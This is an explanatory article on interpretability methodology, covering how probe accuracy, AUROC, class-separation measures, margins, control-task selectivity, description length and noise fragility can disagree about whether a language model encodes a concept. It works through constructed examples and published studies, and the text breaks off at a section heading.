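# When probe accuracy and representational geometry disagree about whether a model encodes a concept

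## What a probe score and a geometric measure each tell you

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher runs a set of texts through the network and records the intermediate numbers it computes. The researcher then labels each text for some concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a word is a noun, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Researchers now apply it to large language models and to safety-relevant concepts, such as truthfulness, deception and whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

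A probe score is one of several measurements that the same recorded activations allow, though researchers often treat a high score as proof that the network represents the concept. They can also measure how far apart the two classes lie, how far the examples sit from the probe's boundary, which way the probe points, and whether editing the activations changes the model's output. These measurements can disagree, and some of the disagreements follow from arithmetic alone.

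### From text to activations to a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for every token. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, fed question-and-answer pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and kept the activations at the last token of each answer. This gave 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each pair, one from the input embedding and one from each layer. Researchers often use the last token because each position in such a model draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last position can carry information about the whole text.

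A linear probe gives each activation x a score, w·x + b, where w holds one weight per dimension and b is an offset. It predicts that the concept is present when the score is above zero. The points with a score of zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give a typical training recipe. They divide the labelled activations from one layer into training, validation and test parts. They standardise each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and take both figures from the training part alone. Then they look for the w and b that minimise

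average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where y is +1 for examples of the concept and −1 for the rest. The logarithm shrinks as an example moves further onto its correct side, while the term with λ penalises large weights. They try several values of λ, keep the one with the best validation accuracy, refit the probe and score it on the test part. The language model's own weights never change, and the procedure starts afresh at the next layer.

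Even with a recipe this simple, the score depends partly on how the probe is trained. Across six models and six datasets, logistic regression with a tuned penalty scored 3.5 percentage points higher, averaged over layers, than with an untuned penalty on the same activations.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) treats a rise in accuracy as a sign that the classes are becoming more linearly separable. If accuracy is above chance, the concept is decodable, but it is harder to say how far above chance a good score should be. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what to compare it with. Some studies compare the score with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label, some with a probe on simpler word vectors, and some with a probe on a randomised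 copy of the network. Probes can still extract a good deal of information from a randomised network.

AUROC takes every pair of one positive and one negative example and counts how often the positive scores higher:

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher) / (all positive–negative pairs)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the probe ranks the examples backwards. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can survive a shift that ruins accuracy. Suppose the activations on new data all shift by the same large amount along w. The probe then classifies every example as positive, and accuracy on balanced classes falls to 50 per cent, but the AUROC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed.

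### Class separation, margin and direction

Class separation describes how far apart the classes lie relative to their spread, and measuring it requires no classifier. One common version is the silhouette score, which Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, used to compare five collections of chest X-rays. For each point, take the mean distance to the other points of its own class (d_own) and the mean distance to the points of the opposite class (d_other). Then

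s = (d_other − d_own) / max(d_own, d_other)

and the silhouette of the dataset is the average of s over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better-separated classes.

The Fisher ratio compares variances. It divides the squared distance between the class averages, or centroids, by the variance within the classes:

F = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (within-class variance)

Papers compute that denominator in different ways, and the choice matters a great deal. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler related measure, the separation ratio, which is the distance between centroids divided by the average distance of points from their own centroid.

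Margin and probe direction both come from a trained probe. An example's margin is its signed distance from the decision boundary in activation units, y(w·x + b)/‖w‖, which is positive if the example is on the correct side. The probe direction is w/‖w‖, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and pointing toward higher scores. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

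Probe selectivity is a probe's score on the real task minus its score on a control task, which keeps the same inputs but assigns the labels at random. Ablation means removing a direction, subspace or feature from the activations to see how the output changes. Steering means adding a vector to the activations, x ← x + αv, to see how the output changes.

### Two clouds in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose each of two classes forms a round Gaussian cloud in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in every dimension. The centroids are at −2 and +2 along a single axis, and the other 999 dimensions contain only noise.

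The best linear probe puts all its weight on the informative axis and sets its boundary at zero. It misclassifies an example only when noise along that axis moves the example more than two standard deviations toward the boundary. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(2), or about 97.7 per cent, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) along a direction is the distance between the class centroids along it divided by the within-class standard deviation along it. For balanced Gaussian classes, AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), a textbook result that *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) builds on. Here the SNR is 4, so the AUROC is about 0.998.

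Now the silhouette. Two points from the same class differ in each dimension by a random amount with variance 2, so their typical distance is √2,000, or 44.72. Two points from opposite classes have the same noise between them plus the gap of 4, which adds 16 to the squared distance. Their typical distance is √2,016, or 44.90. The silhouette is then

(44.90 − 44.72) / 44.90 ≈ 0.004

Judging by that number alone, the classes overlap almost completely, and in raw distance they do. A point's neighbours are nearly as likely to come from the wrong class as from its own, because the 999 noisy dimensions contribute far more to the distance than the informative one. The probe gives the noisy dimensions zero weight, so they don't affect its predictions.

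The separation ratio is also low, at 4/√1,000, or about 0.13. If the same two centroids were in ten dimensions instead of 1,000, the silhouette would be about 0.24, and the best probe would still score 97.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues describe the silhouette as independent of dimensionality, which this example contradicts. Their comparison is mostly unaffected, because one network maps all five datasets into the same 1,024 dimensions.

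The value of the Fisher ratio depends on which formula is used. *EMOTION2SKILL* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which extracts emotion directions from a language model, sums the between-class and within-class variances over all dimensions and divides the first total by the second. Hossain and colleagues also sum over dimensions, but they divide the full squared distance between the centroids by the sum of both classes' variances. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of toxicity classifiers, averages the variances over dimensions instead of summing them. One can also measure the ratio only along the direction that best separates the classes, which gives the square of what Ying and colleagues call the Fisher distance.

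| Version of the Fisher ratio | Calculation for the two clouds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class over within-class variance, both summed over dimensions (Lin and colleagues) | 4 / 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Squared centroid distance over both classes' summed variances (Hossain and colleagues) | 16 / 2,000 | 0.008 |
| Squared centroid distance over both classes' averaged variances (Sahoo and colleagues, toxicity study) | 16 / 2 | 8 |
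| Squared Fisher distance, along the best direction (Ying and colleagues) | 16 / 1 | 16 |

The same data give a Fisher ratio of 0.004 or 8, depending on the formula. A Fisher ratio is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its formula, since one paper could report that the classes barely separate and another that they separate strongly, both with correct arithmetic.

The averaged ratio of 8 agrees with the probe, but that agreement depends on the noise being equal in all directions. If the variance along the informative axis rises from 1 to 100 and the other variances stay the same, the best probe's accuracy falls to 58 per cent. The averaged ratio falls only from 8 to 7.3, because a change in one dimension out of a thousand has little effect on the average.

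The clouds also show that very different probe directions can get the same score. Two directions that tilt 45 degrees from the informative axis into the noise, on opposite sides, each have an SNR of 2.83 and an AUROC of about 0.977. They are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Ying and colleagues propose a cosine that weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it, which gives the two directions a similarity of 0.67. On real activations, they tested how well each cosine predicts a probe's AUROC on a new dataset. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variance in AUROC in every condition they tried, and the ordinary cosine for as little as 6 per cent.

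Accuracy also trades off against stability of direction. Gao and colleagues compared their logistic probe with the simplest alternative, the line from one centroid to the other. The two directions coincide in the round clouds. On real activations, the logistic probe was 7.2 points more accurate, averaged over layers, but the centroid line's direction changed less on average when they dropped a fifth of the data and refit.

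Lin and colleagues provide a small case of class separation and accuracy disagreeing in a real network rather than a constructed one. At several layers of Qwen3-8B, they sorted texts into 27 emotions by finding the emotion direction closest to each activation. Between layers 20 and 22, the Fisher ratio, which measures class separation, fell from 1.52 to 1.21, while accuracy rose from 21.7 to 30.5 per cent. In contrast, *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K* (2024) compared sets of image classes within the features of one vision network and found that probe accuracy and silhouette rose and fell together almost perfectly (R² above 0.98). Using a single network probably helps, since much the same irrelevant dimensions then affect every set.

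### Four clusters and a useless straight line

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose four tight clusters of equal size sit at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A cluster is labelled positive when its two coordinates have different signs and negative when they have the same sign, which is the exclusive-or pattern.

A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, makes no errors. A straight line can put at most three of the four corners on the correct side, so no linear probe exceeds 75 per cent accuracy. Both class centroids lie at the centre of the square, so every version of the Fisher ratio is zero.

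A linear probe with 75 per cent accuracy has an AUROC of only 0.5. Each class is symmetric about the centre, so along any direction, a positive example scores higher than a negative one exactly half the time.

The exclusive-or clusters have a respectable silhouette score. Half of a point's own class is right beside it and half is across the diagonal, 2.83 away, so the mean distance to its own class is 1.41. The whole opposite class is 2 away, which gives a score of (2 − 1.41)/2, or 0.29. That is about seventy times the score for the two Gaussian clouds, even though a linear probe separates the exclusive-or classes much less well.

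*Sparsity-Probe* (2021) points out that linear separability misses any separation that is not linear. One way to check for this is to train a nonlinear probe on the same activations and compare its score with the linear probe's. Aiersilan did this for truthful and hallucinated answers in three models and four datasets. A small neural network never beat the linear probe by more than 0.01 AUROC, so the separation between those answers does not look like exclusive-or, a pattern that a linear probe cannot separate.

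### Multiplying everything by eight

If we multiply every activation in the two clouds by 8, the average example's distance from the boundary grows from 2 units to 16. This doesn't mean the model represents the concept more strongly. The probe can divide its weights by 8 and produce exactly the same scores as before, since (w/8)·(8x) + b = w·x + b, so accuracy and AUROC don't change. The margin grows only because its formula divides by ‖w‖, which is now an eighth of what it was.

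The silhouette and the Fisher ratio do not change either, since the factor of 8 cancels between numerator and denominator. In practice, a trained probe's accuracy may shift slightly, because smaller weights incur a smaller penalty under the same λ. Standardising the coordinates first removes that effect.

If activations grow from one layer to the next or during training, margins grow with them even if nothing about the concept has changed. Comparing margins therefore requires a measure of scale from the same activations, such as the within-class standard deviation along the probe direction.

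Standardising can also change the geometric measures, because it rescales some dimensions more than others. In the two clouds, the informative axis has a total variance of 5 (1 from the noise and 4 from the gap between the classes), and every other dimension has a variance of 1. Standardising shrinks the informative axis by a factor of √5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The silhouette drops from 0.004 to 0.0008 and the averaged Fisher ratio from 8 to 1.6, but the best probe still scores 97.7 per cent.

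### Any labelling will do

In their study of reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues trained probes on 750 questions, using Qwen3-14B activations with 5,120 dimensions each. With so many more dimensions than questions, a linear boundary can reproduce any labelling of the training points, even a random one.

The reason is that a probe with 5,120 weights has to satisfy only 750 equations of the form w·x = y. If the activations are linearly independent, a solution exists for every choice of labels. Cover's theorem of 1965 gives the exact count. As *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, for m points in general position in n dimensions, the number of two-class labellings that a boundary through the origin can produce is

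2 × Σ C(m − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to n − 1

where C(m − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m − 1. General position means that no n or fewer of the points are linearly dependent. With m = 750 and n = 5,120 the sum takes in every nonzero term and comes to 2⁷⁴⁹, so the total is 2⁷⁵⁰, which is all the labellings there are. The guarantee ends once the points outnumber the dimensions, though not abruptly. If one keeps adding randomly labelled points, the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows, the expected number that remain separable is twice the dimension, or 10,240 here.

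Real activations need not be in general position, and if two identical activations had different labels, no probe could classify both correctly. Still, Gao and colleagues report that the labelled activations in probing work are often nearly linearly separable. Perfect accuracy on training data is therefore no evidence about whether the model encodes a concept. Separability is also a reason for the penalty λ, since without it the weights could grow without bound while the loss kept falling.

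The standard remedy is to test the probe on held-out data. A probe that has fitted 750 coin-flip labels will score about 50 per cent on new ones. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures how small a random subspace can be before the classes stop being linearly separable in it. This requires no training and no held-out set.

Held-out data guards against memorisation only if the test examples do not share whatever the probe memorised. In Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a linear probe reached 71.2 per cent accuracy on random labels attached to word types, because words recur across the training and test data. Choosing the layer by its held-out score can also inflate the result. Aiersilan uses the same held-out scores to choose the best layer and to report its performance, whereas Gao and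 colleagues choose the layer on validation data before evaluating it on the test data.

Held-out data also doesn't help when the label is correlated with something else. Sahoo and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using 250 questions for each type, with each type drawn from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, their probe reached 100 per cent accuracy under cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth. The separation ratios were above 1 for every pair of classes, so accuracy and class separation agreed. But the benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and in the number of answer options, and the held-out questions differ in the same ways. After the researchers removed from the representations everything that benchmark identity, option count and response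 length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, against a chance level of 33.3 per cent.

The design does not support their conclusion that the separation came entirely from format. Each kind of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so removing benchmark identity also removed the label, and accuracy had to collapse whatever the model represents. They acknowledge that this step may also remove genuine signal. The result does show that an experiment built this way cannot distinguish reasoning mode from benchmark, however high the probe's accuracy.

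### Is it there, how is it arranged, and does the model use it?

A probe's score on held-out data is evidence about whether an activation contains information about the concept. Containing that information is a weak property on its own. Hewitt and Liang point out that if an activation preserves its input without loss, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A probe score is therefore more informative when we restrict the kind of probe, the amount of data, and what else in the data could predict the label.

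Class separation, margin, probe direction and the gap between linear and nonlinear probes describe how the information is arranged. The two clouds and the four clusters both fully or almost fully encode their labels, but they differ on nearly all of these measures. The arrangement matters when someone wants to use the information. A monitor that takes a single weighted sum needs a good linear direction, and a method that groups activations by distance needs activations from the same class to be close together.

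Neither kind of measurement can show whether the model uses the information. Suppose that in the two-cloud example every later layer of the network has zero weight on the informative axis. The probe still scores 97.7 per cent and every geometric measure keeps its value, but the axis has no effect on the model's output. Belinkov attributes the problem to the probing method, in which the researcher trains the probe separately from the model and without regard to the model's own task.

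Evidence that a model uses a concept has to come from interventions such as steering, ablation or amnesic probing, which removes the linearly decodable information about a concept and measures the change in behaviour. Interventions need controls as much as probes do. When Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B along the line between two reasoning modes, the model correctly answered 40 per cent of questions it had previously got wrong. Twenty random directions of the same length averaged 31.7 per cent, and about a quarter of them did at least as well as the targeted one (p = 0.286), so the 40 per cent doesn't show that the targeted direction had a specific effect. With at most 15 questions, however, the test could easily have missed a modest real effect.

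## Part of speech in ELMo: equal accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 and used them to re-examine a common finding about ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo computes a vector for each word from its spelling, then passes the vectors through two recurrent layers that read the sentence in both directions. Several studies had found that probes predict a word's part of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second. Probes on the second layer also barely outperformed probes on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of these results came from the layers and how much from the probes.

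### A random tag for every word

The method depends on the difference between a word type, such as *run*, and its tokens, the separate occurrences of *run* in a text. In the real task, a probe receives the activation for one token and predicts one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The training data were 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus annotated with parts of speech.

To build the control task, the researchers randomly assigned a tag to each word type in the vocabulary, following the frequencies of the real tags. If *run* drew "adverb", every token of *run* was tagged as an adverb in both the training and held-out sentences. They then trained a new probe of the same design on the same activations with the random tags, and subtracted its score on the held-out sentences from the score of the probe trained on the real tags.

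ELMo can't have learned the random tags, because the researchers drew them independently of the language. But its activations carry information about which word they belong to, so a probe can memorise a tag for each word and reuse it in the held-out sentences. The best possible control score is the share of held-out tokens whose word type occurs in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

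On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. Shrinking it to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not improve selectivity.

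### The second layer against random weights

Hewitt and Liang ran the same probes on both ELMo layers and on an untrained network. This network passes ELMo's trained word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, so it mixes in context without having learned anything about context.

| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Multilayer: real | Multilayer: control | Multilayer: selectivity |
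|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the multilayer probe, the second layer scores 97.0 per cent and the untrained network 97.1, so from accuracy alone one would conclude that the second layer has learned nothing about part of speech. With the linear probe, it leads the untrained network by only 0.3 points.

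The linear probe is, however, 10.8 points more selective on the second layer than on the untrained network, mostly because it is much worse at memorising random tags on the second layer. It predicts the real tags equally well on both. Hewitt and Liang infer that, on the second layer, the probe must be relying not on word identity but on information the trained layer has computed from context.

Their explanation relies on word identity being a strong clue to part of speech. The paper's accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates this with an invented language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The model's representation separates Q from the other two but does not separate R from S. If the word can also be identified from the activation, a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and its score will make it look as though the model itself distinguishes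 them.

The same reasoning might explain why the first layer beats the second by 0.6 points in accuracy but is 5.4 points less selective. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so word identity is easier to read from it. But the control score measures only how well a probe *can* use word identity when nothing else helps, not how much the probe relied on it in the real task. The blog post accepts that comparing the two layers raises the question again without settling it.

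The pattern is also less general than Hewitt and Liang suggest. They say the second layer is more selective for every probe, both on part of speech and on a dependency task, which is to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. But on the dependency task, their simplest probe is more selective on the first layer than on the second (6.7 versus 6.2), and 5.2 points more accurate.

Two years later, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the word-identity account more directly in *Conditional probing* (2021). They trained one probe on the word vector alone and another on the word vector together with a layer's activation. The difference between their scores measures what the layer adds to the word vector. For fine-grained part-of-speech tags, the ordinary comparison, which subtracts a word-vector probe's score from a layer probe's, gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for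 the second. Conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. Word identity does seem to account for most of the first layer's lead, but controlling for it brings the second layer level at best.

### Does it matter if the probe learned the task?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question behind control tasks. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between an activation R and a tag T:

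I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss cannot be smaller than H(T | R), so a probe with lower loss always gives a closer estimate of H(T | R). On this view, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

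They also object to penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. A lookup table with no trained weights can solve the control task as well as anything can, by returning the tag each word had in training and guessing the most frequent tag for new words. The control task also removes ambiguity, since *love* becomes either always a noun or always a verb.

Pimentel and colleagues' definition makes it impossible to compare layers. They prove that if an activation preserves the sentence without loss, it contains exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. That would hold equally for ELMo's second layer and for a random network that loses nothing. Anyone who compares layers must therefore care about how easily a probe can extract the information, which Pimentel and colleagues concede is reasonable but hard to define.

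In their own experiments, they estimated how much more information about part of speech BERT, another early language model, provides than fixed word vectors do. In theory this difference cannot be negative, but the estimate was zero or below in six of eleven languages, because finite training data left the BERT probe further below its best possible performance than the word-vector probe. In practice, a probe's score always depends on both how much information a representation contains and how easily the probe can learn to extract it.

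Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, make a similar point with algebra. A probe's loss equals H(T) − I(T; R) plus a term for how badly the probe fits the true distribution, so a low loss can come from an informative activation or from a well-fitted probe. They conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid after all. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, selectivity correlated only weakly (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.16) with the control that Pimentel and colleagues propose, which removes context from the activation instead of randomising the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless say that the two agree closely. Accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same control agreed no better with each other.

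### Counting bits instead of errors

Description length is one measure of ease of extraction. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

In the simpler of their two versions, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the data without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With K possible tags and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

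L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where the sum runs over all later examples and p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe finds it early and the later blocks cost little. If the probe has to memorise word by word, it keeps meeting words it has not seen, and the total grows.

Accuracy and description length give different results for ELMo's word vectors, which come before either recurrent layer. A multilayer probe on these vectors scored 93.7 per cent on real tags and 96.3 per cent on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none.

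The real tags took 96 kilobits to encode from the first recurrent layer and 115 from the second, while the random tags took 515 and 717. Voita and Titov's figures thus confirm that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, but part of speech is harder to extract from it too. In an experiment on a different corpus, they got 216 kilobits from the trained second layer and 294 from the same layer with random weights. Their other version of the measure, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave a narrower gap, 252 against 273.

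A different method therefore supports the claim that the second layer has learned something about part of speech, but not the stronger claim that it represents part of speech better than the first layer. Voita and Titov also found that changing the random seed alone reversed the accuracy ranking of the two layers, so differences of a tenth or two are weak evidence that either layer is better.

### A probe that looked unselective

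In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that control tasks and random networks gave contradictory results. They trained a prefix, a series of artificial input vectors that makes the model output the label itself, instead of training a classifier on activations. The prefix scored 94.28 per cent for part of speech on GPT-2. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights it scored 13.14 per cent, barely above the 12.58 per cent from always guessing the most frequent tag. A multilayer probe scored 47.89 per cent on the random copy. By this test, the prefix learned much less on its own than the multilayer probe did.

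The control task gave the opposite result. The prefix scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, so its selectivity was 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the multilayer probe and 40.81 for a linear one. When Li and colleagues repeated the control task on the random copy, the prefix scored only 7.66 per cent. Its high control score therefore depended on GPT-2's trained activations, from which word identity is easy to read.

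This is a reason against ranking probes by selectivity, because a low value may reflect how well a probe uses the model rather than how much it learns unaided. It is a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which uses the same probe for every layer and relies on control scores varying with the activations.

### Selectivity in newer models

Researchers still use the method, and its results need careful interpretation. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. Some probes predicted inflection, such as past tense or plural. Their accuracy exceeded 90 per cent at most depths in five of the languages, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6. Other probes predicted the lexeme, the base form of a word, such as *walk* for *walked*. In English, their accuracy started at 80 to 100 per cent in early layers,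 but selectivity was close to zero throughout.

Li and Subramani take the second result to mean that surface correlations drive most of the early accuracy, but that doesn't follow. The word form almost entirely determines the lexeme, since *walked* nearly always belongs to *walk*, and it also determines the control labels. If activations encoded word identity perfectly, a probe could succeed at both tasks, and selectivity would again be near zero. A control task based on word types is therefore not very informative about a concept that is itself a property of word types.

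Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (November 2026) tracked selectivity and a new gradient-based measure, Concept Energy, through training in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They trained probes for 12 properties at 19 checkpoints of two open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The control scores barely changed during training. For many properties, including part of speech, the selectivity curve is the accuracy curve shifted down by a nearly constant amount, so it adds little information about when a model acquires a property.

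Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for a word's distance from the word it depends on and for its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Random tags were easier to learn than the real labels because both properties depend heavily on context, whereas word identity is easy to read from Pythia's activations. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't show that the activations lack the property.

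Selectivity can also exceed the real score. Five of the properties were statistics of word sequences, such as how probable a word is given the one before it. Wang and colleagues scored these probes with R², the share of variance explained, which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Their training and test data had no sequences in common, so nothing the control probe learned in training applied to the test data, and its R² fell below zero. Subtracting a negative number raises the result, so a real R² of 0.8 and a control R² of −0.3 would give a selectivity of 1.1, higher than a perfect R² of 1.

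They also report a baseline that, unlike a control score, uses the real labels, so it measures more directly how much of the probe's accuracy could come from word identity. The baseline predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural from the last word before the verb alone, using the most common real label for that word. It is right 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent for the probe on Pythia-410M.

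### What the control has to match

Probes for truthfulness or deception usually classify whole statements or conversations, and these seldom recur between training and test data. What a probe learns from random labels therefore doesn't help it on the test data. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of a three-way probe in 13 models and gets an average accuracy of 33.2 per cent, which is chance. With real labels, accuracy was 69 to 91 per cent. Shuffling the labels can catch errors such as duplicated examples, but otherwise selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, omits control tasks because no word in its training data appears in its test data.

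A control is more useful if it targets something the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning lead to success. Success rates differ by position in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but makes individual outcomes random. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be using information besides position.

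With Hewitt and Liang's control, high selectivity is evidence that memorising labels by word type cannot explain the whole score. It does not rule out a nuisance attribute, which is a property other than the target that happens to correlate with it in the data. The control labels are random, so a control probe gets no help from such an attribute even if the real probe depends on it completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far when it describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

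Sahoo and colleagues' probe scored 100 per cent at distinguishing three kinds of reasoning, each from a different benchmark. It would have easily passed an ordinary control task that gave each question a random label, because a control probe would have scored about 33 per cent, for a selectivity of 67 points. If the control task had instead given each benchmark its own arbitrary label, the control probe would also have scored 100 per cent, and selectivity would have been zero.

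Selectivity, like accuracy, does not show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Li and Subramani steered inflection by adding vectors to activations, but they measured the effect with their own probe, not with the words the model then produced.

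## Moral language during pretraining: accuracy stops moving, margin does not

Accuracy and selectivity both depend on how many examples a probe puts on the correct side of its boundary, regardless of how far from the boundary those examples are. A representation can therefore keep changing after a probe has reached its highest accuracy. This matters for studying when a model acquires a concept during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposes also measuring how much noise the activations can take before the probe fails.

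### Ninety-five per cent by step 4,000

Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with 16 layers, at 37 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The study used 240 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence contains a morally loaded word and the other a neutral one, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". At every checkpoint and layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all the tokens in each sentence and trained a new linear probe on these averages to distinguish the morally loaded sentences from the neutral ones.

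Reblitz-Richardson measured each layer's fragility by adding Gaussian noise to the held-out activations, without retraining the probe, and raising the noise through a fixed list of levels. A layer's critical noise is the first level at which accuracy falls below 60 per cent, so a lower critical noise means a more fragile layer.

| Step | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean critical noise | Critical noise, early layers | Critical noise, late layers |
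|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 73.1 | 9.12 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 94.2 | 18.31 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6 | 18.44 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 94.8 | 10.56 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3 | 4.69 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Part of the early rise in critical noise only reflects accuracy crossing 60 per cent, because a layer below that threshold before any noise is added automatically gets the lowest noise level on the list. The later fall is more interesting because accuracy barely moved between steps 10,000 and 36,000, while mean critical noise dropped by three quarters.

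### What critical noise measures

Suppose a sentence lies at distance m from the boundary, on the correct side. Noise with standard deviation s moves it in every dimension, but only movement along the probe direction can change its predicted label. Along any one direction the noise also has standard deviation s, so the probe still classifies the sentence correctly with probability

Φ(m/s)

This falls to 0.6 when m/s is 0.253, so a sentence 2 units from the boundary reaches the threshold at a noise level of about 7.9.

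Accuracy under noise is the average of Φ(m/s) over all sentences in the test set, where m is negative for each sentence the probe misclassifies. Φ is almost a straight line near the 60 per cent threshold, so critical noise is roughly four times the average margin, unless a few margins are much larger than the rest. One can therefore calculate critical noise from the margins, without adding any noise.

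Reblitz-Richardson argues that fragility also reflects redundancy, because a concept spread over many directions should survive noise that would destroy any one of them. For a linear probe, redundancy affects fragility only by increasing the margin. If 100 dimensions each carry the label as +1 or −1, the best probe weights them equally and gets a margin of 10. A single dimension carrying the label as +10 or −10 gives the same margin and the same critical noise, about 39. Deleting a dimension that carries the label would hardly affect the first representation but would erase the concept from the second. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that fragility cannot separate margin from redundancy, but the derivation implies the stronger claim that fragility contains no information about redundancy beyond the margin.

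### Most of the movement is scale

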